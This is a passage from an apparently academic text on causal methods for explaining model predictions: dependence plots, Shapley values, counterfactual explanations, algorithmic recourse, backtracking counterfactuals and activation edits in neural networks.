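Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict salary from parental income and school funding. Its total dependence plot rose clearly with income, roughly matching the true total effect. Its partial dependence plot rose slightly, although the true direct effect is negative. This is probably because income and funding were so closely linked that the data included almost no rich parents with poorly funded schools. The partial dependence plot correctly described the model, which had not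 learned the direct effect.

Real data can produce a reversal too. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells and plotted its prediction for one protein against the level of another, PKA. The partial dependence plot sloped downward, but the total dependence plot, which used biologists' knowledge of how the proteins affect one another, sloped upward.

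The method can also show how a program depends on something that is not one of its inputs. For example, an auditor could include gender in the causal model of a loan program's inputs and see how it would affect the output through income or job history, even if the application form does not ask for gender. A partial dependence plot cannot show this dependence.

These plots rely on the causal model of the inputs, and Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong model can produce a misleading plot. They suggest plotting the range of curves when several causal graphs are plausible. If the inputs have no hidden common causes, the graph and the data determine the average curve, but the curves for individual records are counterfactuals and also depend on the causal model's equations.

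A total dependence plot describes the program's output, even when the model of the inputs is right. For the pneumonia program, the plot could correctly show that developing asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk, but that would be no reason to send asthma patients home.

### Shapley values and missing features

Plots cover many cases, but an applicant usually wants to know about one prediction. The most widely used scores for this purpose come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture: let the participants join one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises when they join, and average over all the orders in which they could join. For a prediction, the participants are the features. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features,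 is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

For a given v, this is the only division that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Features that always make the same difference to v must get equal scores, and a feature that never makes a difference must get zero. If one v is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. The conditions do not specify how to choose v. Most programs cannot run with a field missing, so the analyst has to decide what to put there.

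One option is marginal averaging, which fills the missing fields with values drawn from the whole population, so v(S) is the partial dependence at the known values. The other is conditional averaging, which draws the missing values only from cases that match the known ones. Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in 2017 when they introduced SHAP, the best-known software for these scores, but they approximated it with the marginal version because it is hard to compute.

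Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a tiny example to argue that the approximation was right and the original proposal wrong. The program is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. For a case where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
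|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averaging, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/4. With marginal averaging, x₁ adds 1/2 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0.

Conditional averaging thus gives half of the credit to an input that the program never uses. Janzing and colleagues explain the error by separating two things that usually have the same value: a real feature of a person, such as their income, and the number in the program's income field. The real features may affect one another, but the numbers in the fields do not. For the program's output Ŷ,

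E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_C)],

where the intervention is on the fields. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of every program. Marginal Shapley values are therefore built from correct answers to questions about the model. Janzing and colleagues warned others not to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately, and its developers later changed the component for decision trees to match.

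### The case for conditional averaging

Marginal averaging requires running the program on cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the example. With real data, these cases might include a pregnant man or a ten-year-old with 20 years of work experience, and nothing in the training data shows what the output should be for them.

In a variation on the example, the programs x₁, x₂ and x₁·x₂ give the same output in every case that occurs. Conditional averaging gives scores of 1/4 and 1/4 for all three. Marginal averaging gives 1/2 and 0 for x₁, 0 and 1/2 for x₂, and 1/4 and 1/4 for x₁·x₂. Someone who cares only about how a program treats real people might see no reason for the scores to differ.

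A developer can also manipulate feature scores to hide discrimination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a developer trains a program to discriminate in realistic cases but not in the unrealistic ones that some scoring software generates. Restricting the software to realistic cases prevents this attack, but it requires a good model of which cases are realistic.

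These are good reasons to distrust marginal scores that depend heavily on impossible inputs, but they do not make conditional scores causal. A conditional score measures association, or how much an observer should revise their guess about the output after learning a feature's value. A regulator who asks whether a loan program uses the applicant's postcode needs the marginal score, because the conditional score for postcode can be positive even if the program never uses it. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal scores as the default for tabular data, along with a discussion of conditional scores when some features are inherently linked.

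### Causal Shapley values

Both versions ignore the direction of causation among the real features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use it by defining

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where, unlike in the account of Janzing and colleagues, the intervention changes the real features. The features outside S then respond if the known ones affect them.

Take the two identical features again, both equal to 1, but let the program be f = x₂. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 makes x₂ equal to 1 as well and raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Setting x₂ to 1 does the same, so whichever comes first gets the credit. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₁ has no effect on x₂ or on the output. The same is true if a hidden common cause makes the features equal. The scores are:

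| Version | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, whatever the graph | 0 | 1/2 |
| Conditional, whatever the graph | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0 | 1/2 |
| Causal, if a hidden cause produces both | 0 | 1/2 |

The program and the data are the same in every row, so only the graph can show which causal score is correct.

Heskes and colleagues argue that marginal scores leave out root causes that act through other features. In their example, a program predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature on two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal scores are the same for both days, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter. Suppose the program predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree, and the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 12 in autumn and 4 in winter. On both days the prediction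 is 300 above average, and marginal averaging credits all 300 to the temperature and none to the season.

With causal averaging, each feature's contribution depends on which feature comes first. If the season comes first on the winter day, it lowers the expected number by 600, and the temperature then raises it by 900. If the temperature comes first, it adds 300 and the season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −300 for the season and +600 for the temperature. On the autumn day, the scores are +100 for the season and +200 for the temperature. The program does not use the season, so the season's scores are entirely indirect effects. The method of Heskes and colleagues reports direct and indirect effects separately.

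Averaging the two orders is a convention. Asymmetric Shapley values instead use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give −600 and +900 on the winter day. Heskes and colleagues think that people may prefer this method for chains of events in time, because they tend to credit or blame the root cause. But they show that it can be fragile. Suppose a program computes "exclusive or" from two independent fair coins, and the output is 1. Adding the first coin in either order leaves the expected output at 1/2, and adding the second raises it to 1, so each coin scores 1/4 on average. If the analyst declares that one coin precedes the other, even though neither affects the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the earlier coin and 1/2 for the later one. The individual effects used to compute such scores are facts about the program and the causal model, but the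 division of credit also depends on the convention.

Averages can also hide an effect completely. In one of Zhao's examples, the inputs are 1 or −1, the program returns x₂, and x₂ is the product of x₁ and an unrecorded fair coin flip, also 1 or −1. Changing x₁ in the real world would also change x₂, which would reverse the output in every case. Yet the average output is 0 whether x₁ is 1 or −1, so x₁ scores zero on the marginal, conditional and causal versions. The treatment that cured half of the patients and harmed the other half showed the same pattern. Gao and Zhao, in *Counterfactual Explanability of Black-Box Prediction Models*, propose a measure of importance that uses counterfactual outcomes and a causal graph of the inputs.

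### Suppression

So far the scores have concerned a program's output. Researchers also use them to learn about the outcome itself, for instance to look for risk factors for a disease, and then a correct score can be very misleading. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. Their model of the measured glucose level is

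G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and Y = 1 means that the patient has diabetes. Carbohydrate averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

An accurate program still has to use both the glucose level and the amount of carbohydrate eaten. At a glucose level of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate and about 2% if the patient ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. More carbohydrate lowers the program's output, so a large breakfast gets a negative Shapley value. This value correctly describes the program, but a reader might mistakenly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

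Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if, like breakfast, it helps the prediction by removing noise from another feature. The misleading association arises because breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and holding a common effect fixed creates an association between its causes, as with the two coin tosses.

Looking at one feature at a time would avoid the problem, since breakfast alone gives no information about diabetes. It would also miss features that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs of an "exclusive or". Martin and Haufe therefore keep the Shapley formula but change how they treat the context, the set S of features already known. They score feature X_j by averaging

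E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

over the possible contexts. They observe the feature under study but set the others by intervention. Setting the glucose level cuts it off from both breakfast and diabetes, so learning about the breakfast then leaves the probability of diabetes at 15%. The breakfast scores zero with or without glucose in the context.

A feature with a score of zero can still improve the program's predictions. Without the breakfast data, the best estimate at a glucose level of 140 would be about 61% for every patient, however much they had eaten. A positive score does not mean that the feature affects the outcome. High glucose still gets a positive score, although in this model glucose is only a sign of diabetes and changing it would not cure anyone. The new scores measure how informative a feature is, without the associations that come from holding common effects fixed. They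 require a correct causal graph, and Martin and Haufe assume that the variables in it have no hidden common causes.

### Scores from a learned graph

Few analysts have a causal graph ready, so in *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn one from the data. Their software uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes the line between any two that a statistical test finds independent given some others. The algorithm then works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each causal link by regression. The software computes causal Shapley values with the learned graph, multiplies each one by the feature's share of the total causal strength, and rescales the results so that they add up to the right total. Ng and colleagues report that this lowers the scores of features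 that merely correlate with the target.

When the tests cannot settle the causal directions, the software averages over the remaining alternatives. For the two coins, where the effect of X on Y is either 0.8 or 0, the average would be 0.4, which is wrong in both cases.

A missing arrow is a more serious error because it can leave a feature with no path to the target in the learned graph. Ng and colleagues prove that such a feature scores zero. This holds whatever the program does, although they present it as a desirable property. Suppose a loan program refuses applicants from certain postcodes, and the learned graph has no path from postcode to repayment. The postcode would score zero even if changing that field alone turned every refusal into an approval, so an auditor could not use the score to find out what the program responds to.

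The weighting can also give wrong scores when the graph is right. Suppose two independent features cause an outcome, and the program predicts it perfectly as x₁ + 4x₂. In one case, x₁ is 3 above its average, which contributes +3, and x₂ is 0.5 below, which contributes −2, so the prediction is 1 above average. The features' shares of the causal strength are 1/5 and 4/5. Multiplying the contributions by these shares gives +0.6 and −1.6, which add up to −1. To restore the total of +1, the software has to reverse both signs, so the feature that raised the prediction scores −0.6 and the feature that lowered it scores +1.6.

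### Readings that the scores do not support

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use feature scores. Among other things, authors should report which output they explain, what they compare it with and how they fill in missing features. Sarpong and Commey also list three common claims that they think no standard score supports without strong further assumptions.

- *The feature caused the prediction.* Conditional scores clearly do not support this, since they can credit an input that the program ignores. For marginal scores, Sarpong and Commey are too strict. They write that the causal reading of Janzing and colleagues requires a correct causal graph, but Janzing and colleagues need none, because they make claims only about the program. A marginal score other than zero does show that the program's output depends on that input.
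- *Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the score.* This is false even for a simple weighted sum, where the marginal score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If people drink two cups of coffee on average, someone who drinks two cups gets a coffee score of zero. One more cup in the coffee field would still change the output.
- *One feature matters more than another in the real world.* The two identical features are a counterexample. A program that uses only x₁ and a program that uses only x₂ are equally accurate, but their marginal scores rank the features in opposite orders.

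## Counterfactual explanations and the advice drawn from them

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. It therefore shows how close an applicant came to approval, which feature scores don't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations to explain automated decisions to the people they affect without describing the program's internals. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

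Counterfactual explanations were proposed to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. The first two purposes mainly require facts about the program. The third also depends on what happens in the world when a person acts.

### The smallest change that flips the output

Let f be the program, x the applicant's form and y′ the desired output. The method searches for the form x′ that minimises

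λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises forms that miss the desired output, and the second measures how far x′ is from the original form. The software raises the weight λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts the search from several random points, which may produce different explanations for the same person.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

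d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median. Dividing by it puts the features on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squares, tends to confine the change to a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

Suppose a program approves a loan if income plus savings is at least 60, in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 is 10 short. If each change is divided by the typical deviation, which is 10 for income and 5 for savings, adding 10 to income gives a distance of 1 and adding 10 to savings gives a distance of 2. The explanation is therefore that the loan would have been approved with an income of 40. With unscaled squared differences, the nearest approved application would instead have an income of 35 and savings of 25.

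Wachter and colleagues show that a poor choice of distance can produce implausible counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences, the answers included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts. The explanations also changed the race of both black students in the example but none of the three white students, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race.

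### One name for two questions

In the loan example, suppose that people's savings follow the rule

savings = 0.5 × income + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects savings. The applicant has U = 20 − 15 = 5. Her total then depends on whether her savings respond to a higher income:

| Income | Total if savings stay at 20 | Total if savings respond |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 37 | 57 | 60.5 |
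| 40 | 60 | 65 |

A counterfactual explanation uses the middle column. The last column comes from the three-step counterfactual, which infers U from the facts, sets the income and recomputes the savings. The two methods give different answers about whether the program would have approved the applicant with an income of 37. Both answers are right, because the first describes the program's response to an edited form and the second describes the program's response to a person who earned more.

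Slides for a 2025 tutorial by MPI-SWS, a German computer science institute, describe the difference using the three levels of causal questions: despite its name, a counterfactual explanation answers an interventional question. It sets every input at once, some to new values and the others to their old ones, so it doesn't require inferring anything about the applicant's hidden circumstances. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead.

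Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats the inputs as independent, and they defend this choice. One use of an explanation is to check the records for mistakes. If the bank typed 30 for an income that was really 40, correcting the entry would leave the recorded savings at 20, so the middle column gives the right answer. They also argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to a lay audience. Their kind of explanation describes only what the program's output depends on, whether or not that dependence reflects anything real. In their comparison, if a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

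This is a good defence of the explanation as a statement about the program, but it doesn't cover the third purpose, advice about what to do next. Wachter and colleagues partly recognise this when they suggest calculating changes in income and career together, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation.

In the loan example, an applicant who follows the explanation gets the loan but works harder than necessary. In other cases the advice fails. Suppose a different program adds a person's income to twice their years in the current job, and again requires a total of 60. Someone with an income of 40 and five years in the job has a total of 50, so the explanation gives 50 as the income needed. If this person reaches that income by changing employers, their years in the job drop to zero, so the total is still 50.

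In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a program predicts the yield of a rice paddy, and a counterfactual explanation recommends a site at a higher elevation. But a rise of 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield at the new site may be no better than at the old one.

They prove that changing the features in an explanation is generally guaranteed to produce the form it describes only if those features have no descendants among the other features. Otherwise, the person would also have to keep the descendants from changing. The applicant with an income of 40 would have to stop her savings from growing, which would be pointless, and the rice growers would need a heated greenhouse.

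### Recourse through interventions

Algorithmic recourse is the process by which a person gets an unfavourable automated decision reversed. Karimi and colleagues recommend searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest form:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x).

Here h is the program's decision, A is a set of interventions on the person's features, and x_A is the form that results once everything downstream has responded. They assume additive noise, as in the savings rule. Each feature that the person does not change directly then takes the value

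old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes),

where f is the feature's equation without its noise term. If the applicant's income rises to 36.7, her savings become 20 + 18.3 − 15 = 23.3, which brings the total to 60. A rise of about 6.7 is therefore enough. In plain euros, this form is as far from the original as the one with an income of 40, since the total has to rise by 10 in either case. The advice is cheaper because the applicant has to bring about only 6.7 of the change herself.

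The search depends on which actions are possible. Karimi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feature: those that cannot change, such as race; those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and those a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance. They also distinguish actions that add to a feature from actions that fix its value. Borrowing money from relatives adds to a person's savings, and the person can still save from their income. An ordinary do-intervention would instead fix savings at a new value and make them independent of income. Assuming the wrong kind of action could lead to a wrong prediction of the recommendation's effect.

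They tried the method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man whom the program classified as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. By their measure of effort, the easiest intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period from 24 months to 22. This took 42% less effort than waiting six years, although he may not have wanted a smaller loan. Across 50 people, actions based on explanations took an average of 39% more effort than the easiest interventions when the program was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

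These percentages depend on the causal model, which Karimi and colleagues built by assuming a graph and fitting linear equations to the records. Within any such model, the intervention that takes the least effort never takes more effort than a feasible action drawn from an explanation, because the search considers both. The experiment therefore measures how much effort applicants could save if the model is right, but no applicant tried the advice.

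### Advice from an incomplete causal model

Nobody knows the true structural equations for people's savings. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, without such equations, one cannot in general be sure that an action will succeed unless the features a person acts on have no descendants. More data of any kind would not remove the need for the equations.

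To see why, suppose that U is 5 for half of the population and −5 for the other half, regardless of income. Compare two rules for savings:

| | Income up to 35 | Income above 35 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | 0.5 × income + U | 0.5 × income + U |
| Second rule | 0.5 × income + U | 0.5 × income − U |

The second rule reverses people's ranks above an income of 35, as one of the models of the health scores did, so neither a survey nor a randomised experiment could distinguish the two rules. The applicant has U = 5, so with an income of 37 she would have savings of 23.5 and a total of 60.5 under the first rule, but savings of 13.5 and a total of 50.5 under the second. For advice to work under both rules, it would have to recommend an income of 43.3, a rise of 13.3, which is twice the rise needed under the first rule and more than the 10 in the simple explanation.

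Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that will probably work. Both assume that the causal graph is known and the features have no hidden common causes. The first also assumes additive noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and averages the applicant's counterfactual outcomes over many equations that fit the data. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates how an action would affect people who share the features it does not change, such as age and education. In the example, the second method would ignore the applicant's current savings, because a change in income would change them. If everyone in her group had an income between 36.7 and 43.3, half of them would qualify.

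Ignoring her savings can be the better choice if U reflects a one-off event, such as a repair bill or a gift, because next year's value may be different and the group's results are then a better guide. If U reflects a lasting trait such as thrift, it will probably be the same when she applies again, so her present savings are informative. Karimi and colleagues point out that both kinds of factor may be present, and that the two methods can be combined feature by feature.

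Both methods recommend an action only if the program's expected output exceeds the approval threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. In a simulated loan system with seven variables, Karimi and colleagues compared the two methods with others that fit a single set of equations and treat it as true. The table shows how often the recommended action led to approval under the true equations. The last column gives the average size of the recommended changes for the linear classifier, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

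| Method | Linear classifier | Neural network | Random forest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Average over equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

With the true equations, the smallest successful change for the linear classifier averaged 15.8. The single-estimate methods probably failed so often because the smallest change stops exactly at the threshold, where even a slight overestimate of its effects leads to refusal. The averaging method recommended slightly larger changes, which left a margin for error. Advice based on similar people required still larger changes because it has to work for a group.

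The group method did better when the noise was not additive. In a smaller simulation with such noise, its advice worked 100% of the time, compared with 95% for averaging and 70% for a single set of flexible equations. All the methods received the correct graph, however, so these results do not show how they would perform if an arrow were missing or reversed.

### Acceptance and improvement

Recourse, as described so far, aims to change the program's decision, but a bank also cares whether the applicant will repay. Borrowing 10 from relatives would raise the applicant's savings to 30 and get her the loan, but if the form has no field for private debts, the program would not take her new debt into account.

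König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a favourable change in the real outcome "improvement". The two differ most clearly when an input is an effect of the outcome. In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a test only if a program predicts that they are unlikely to have Covid. The program uses symptoms, which infection causes.

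Suppose that 10% of visitors are infected, and that 80% of infected visitors cough, compared with 10% of uninfected visitors. An accurate program gives a visitor with a cough a 47% probability of infection and a visitor without one a 2.4% probability. If a coughing visitor takes cough drops and stops coughing, the program's estimate falls to 2.4%, but the visitor's real probability of infection is still 47%.

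Taking account of the causal relations among the inputs does not solve this problem. The cough drops really do stop the cough, and the program really does respond. The causal model also has to include the outcome itself. König and colleagues therefore define the probability of improvement after an action a as

γ(a) = P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_before),

where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, and look for the cheapest action for which γ(a) reaches a chosen level such as 95%. As long as every action costs something, the search recommends only actions on causes of the outcome. It could recommend vaccination, but never cough drops.

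They argue that this serves both sides. A bank or hospital that promises to accept people who only changed their symptoms makes what they call "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without that promise, it may retrain the program before people return. In the example, if every visitor with a cough took cough drops, nobody would cough, and a retrained program would give everyone a 10% probability of infection.

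An improvement can also bring a guarantee of acceptance. Suppose that, among people who take the recommended action, the program's average score equals the real probability of improvement, γ. Let t be the score needed for acceptance and η the share of people who reach it. Accepted people score at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and therefore

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With a 95% probability of improvement and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% will be accepted. König and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor has the required average within groups of similar people if the action changes causes of the outcome, there are no hidden common causes, and the training data cover the resulting cases. Acting on effects of the outcome can break the link between score and outcome, as the cough drops do.

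They compared three kinds of advice in four simulations, using the correct causal model. In one, an employer's program predicts whether a programmer has senior-level skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Skill affects GitHub activity, but not the reverse. The table gives results for the versions tailored to the individual, with a 95% target for the two causal methods.

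| Advice | Gained the skill | Accepted | Accepted by a retrained program | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Recourse aimed at acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Recourse aimed at improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The first two methods recommended changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more contributions. The third recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. The hundredfold difference in cost between the two kinds of recourse depends on the costs König and colleagues assigned to each action. They set the cost of one extra contribution at 0.0001 and the cost of one more unit of experience or education at 5.

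In another simulation, every input was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could raise the score by changing a mere symptom. Advice aimed at acceptance still led to improvement in less than half of cases. The program accepted anyone whose estimated chance of a good outcome was at least 50%, and the advice that requires the least change raises the estimate only to that threshold.

In three of König and colleagues' simulations, programs retrained on the original data accepted between 60% and 86% of the people who followed advice aimed at acceptance. In the Covid simulation, they accepted more than 90%. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that other programs trained on the same data are unlikely to accept people who follow such advice. However, the cough example suggests that programs retrained on data collected after people have followed the advice could accept far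 fewer of them.

Advice aimed at improvement does not help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. König and colleagues describe a person whom a program classifies as a Covid risk because of a spurious association with their country of origin. Vaccination might get this person admitted, but an explanation that the predicted risk would have been lower with a different country on the form gives them grounds for a complaint. The method of Wachter and colleagues is well suited to contesting decisions in this way, and the fact that it doesn't describe the world outside the model is not a drawback for this use.

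If many people follow the same advice, the population changes too. The MPI-SWS tutorial presents a method that chooses the decision rule and the explanations together, anticipating how applicants will respond. It maximises the average of

π(x) · (P(Y = 1 | x) − c)

over the forms that people submit afterwards. Here π(x) is the probability of approving form x, P(Y = 1 | x) is the chance of repayment given that form, and c reflects the lender's costs. In a credit example, more people would receive loans, and for a large part of the population the chance of repayment would improve. The formula assumes, however, that people who have changed their forms repay as often as people who had such forms all along. That is reasonable if they acted on causes of repayment, but not if they did the equivalent of taking cough drops.

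### Changing the background instead of the laws

Both kinds of recourse concern the effects of an action. People also use counterfactuals when nobody is considering an action, as in "if this visitor had not been coughing, the program would have admitted her". She might not have been coughing because she had taken cough drops, or because she had no infection, in which case she would probably have had no fever either.

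von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give a formal account of the second, backtracking reading, which leaves the equations alone and changes the background factors, preferably by as little as possible. Causes of the altered variable may therefore change along with its effects.

Return to the loan applicant, with an income of 30, U = 5 and savings of 20, and suppose that her savings had been 30. Under an intervention, perhaps a gift, her income stays at 30 and her total is 60. A backtracking answer has to explain where the savings came from:

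| What was different | Income | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only U | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Only income | 50 | 5 | 80 |
| Both, with the smallest sum of squared changes | 34 | 13 | 64 |

All three rows obey the savings rule, so choosing between them requires something else. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution, P(U* | U), for how likely each set of alternative background factors U* is given the actual factors U. The calculation takes pairs of actual and alternative factors, keeps those that match both the facts and the supposition, and works out the other variables from the unchanged equations. If large changes in income are less plausible than large changes in U, the answer moves towards the first row.

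This distribution serves a similar purpose to the distance in Wachter and colleagues' method, but it compares background circumstances instead of forms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that Wachter's method neither intervenes in Pearl's sense nor backtracks, because it keeps the unchanged inputs fixed regardless of how they are causally related.

Backtracking requires less causal knowledge in one respect. Suppose two variables are always equal because the first causes the second, because the second causes the first, or because a common background factor determines both. The effect of intervening on the first depends on which explanation is true. A backtracking counterfactual gives the same answer in all three cases because it depends only on how the background factors determine the final values, so it cannot be used to find out which variable is the cause. It also cannot be used for a supposition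 that violates the equations, such as the two variables having different values.

The appropriate reading depends on the purpose. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that interventions are right for advice, because the applicant needs to know what will follow from her action. Backtracking is better suited to diagnosis, where the question is what would have had to be different for a result to come about. A doctor reviewing a program's diagnosis may want to compare the patient with a plausible healthy patient, rather than with the same patient with one test result altered. In psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined change, but mostly did not when asked about its effects.

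*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) treats the two readings as options within one framework. It defines causation by what holds in the closest alternative states of the world. It shows that backtracking appears once the background conditions in those states may differ from the actual ones, and that an added condition can rule it out. Anyone who offers a counterfactual explanation could likewise state whether it holds fixed the other inputs, the background factors or the causal laws.

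Stumpf and Quinzan's program was trained on simulated systems with 10 variables and still predicted backtracking counterfactuals well on systems with up to 30. Whoever generated the pairs of actual and alternative cases in its training data sets its standard of closeness. For the loan applicant, the program would give a total near 60 if the simulator that generated the pairs rarely changed incomes, and nearer 80 if it changed them freely.

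## What edits to a network's internals can show

Effect plots, feature scores and counterfactual explanations work by changing a program's inputs. Researchers can also change a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a science of the mind whose researchers could record any neuron and set it to any value during a task. Researchers can already do this with artificial networks, limited only by available computing power.

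A network's code is a complete structural causal model, with a known equation for every activation, so the effect of an edit on the output can be computed exactly. Working out what the edited values represent is much harder.

### Four kinds of evidence

"The key next to the counter" takes "is", and "The keys next to the counter" takes "are". A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, usually gets this right. Researchers may want to know where it encodes whether the subject is plural.

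Consider an invented network whose middle layer has four activations. A, B and C each equal 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. D is 0 in every sentence of this kind. The later layers compute

score = 2A + B + 4D

and write "are" if the score is positive and "is" if it is negative. They ignore C. For the sentence about the keys, the score is 3. The table shows what four common methods find in this network when applied to each activation in turn.

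| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: accuracy in decoding number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Ablation: set to 0 | 1, "are" | 2, "are" | 3, "are" | 3, "are" |
| Patch: copy from the singular sentence | −1, "is" | 1, "are" | 3, "are" | 3, "are" |
| Steering: subtract 1 | 1, "are" | 2, "are" | 3, "are" | −1, "is" |

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows an association: the property can be decoded from the activations at that point, but the network may not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes can learn to predict randomly assigned labels, and that a probe's accuracy does not track how much the model's own predictions depend on the property.

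An ablation removes a component, often by setting it to zero. If the output changes, the network depended on that component for that input, but the change does not show what information the component carries. For example, if later layers needed an activation to stay near 5 in every sentence, setting it to zero could garble the verb even though the activation had nothing to do with grammatical number. An unchanged output does not show that the component was unused, either. In the table, no single ablation changes the verb, because A and B back each other up. Setting both to zero leaves a score of 0 and no basis for choosing a verb. Researchers have found that real language models can also compensate for missing components.

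A patch replaces an activation with one copied from a run on another input. The network really produces the copied value, and the two sentences differ only in number, so a changed verb is better evidence about number than an ablation can give. Patching measures an indirect effect, because the input stays the same while one mediator takes the value it would have had with the other input. Here, copying A is sufficient to change the verb. But the ablation showed that A is not necessary, and B matters too, although copying it changes nothing.

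A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations, whatever the input. Subtracting 1 from D makes the network write "is", so researchers can control the verb through D even though D carries no information about the subject. Before calling such a vector the network's representation of grammatical number, Joshi and colleagues would want to know whether it works on other kinds of text, whether its effect is specific, and whether it combines with other interventions as a causal model predicts.

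### Causal abstraction

A researcher who has made such edits may propose a simple causal model of the network in which the subject's number N determines the verb V. The theory of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others developed for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), gives conditions under which a simple model counts as a true description of a complicated one.

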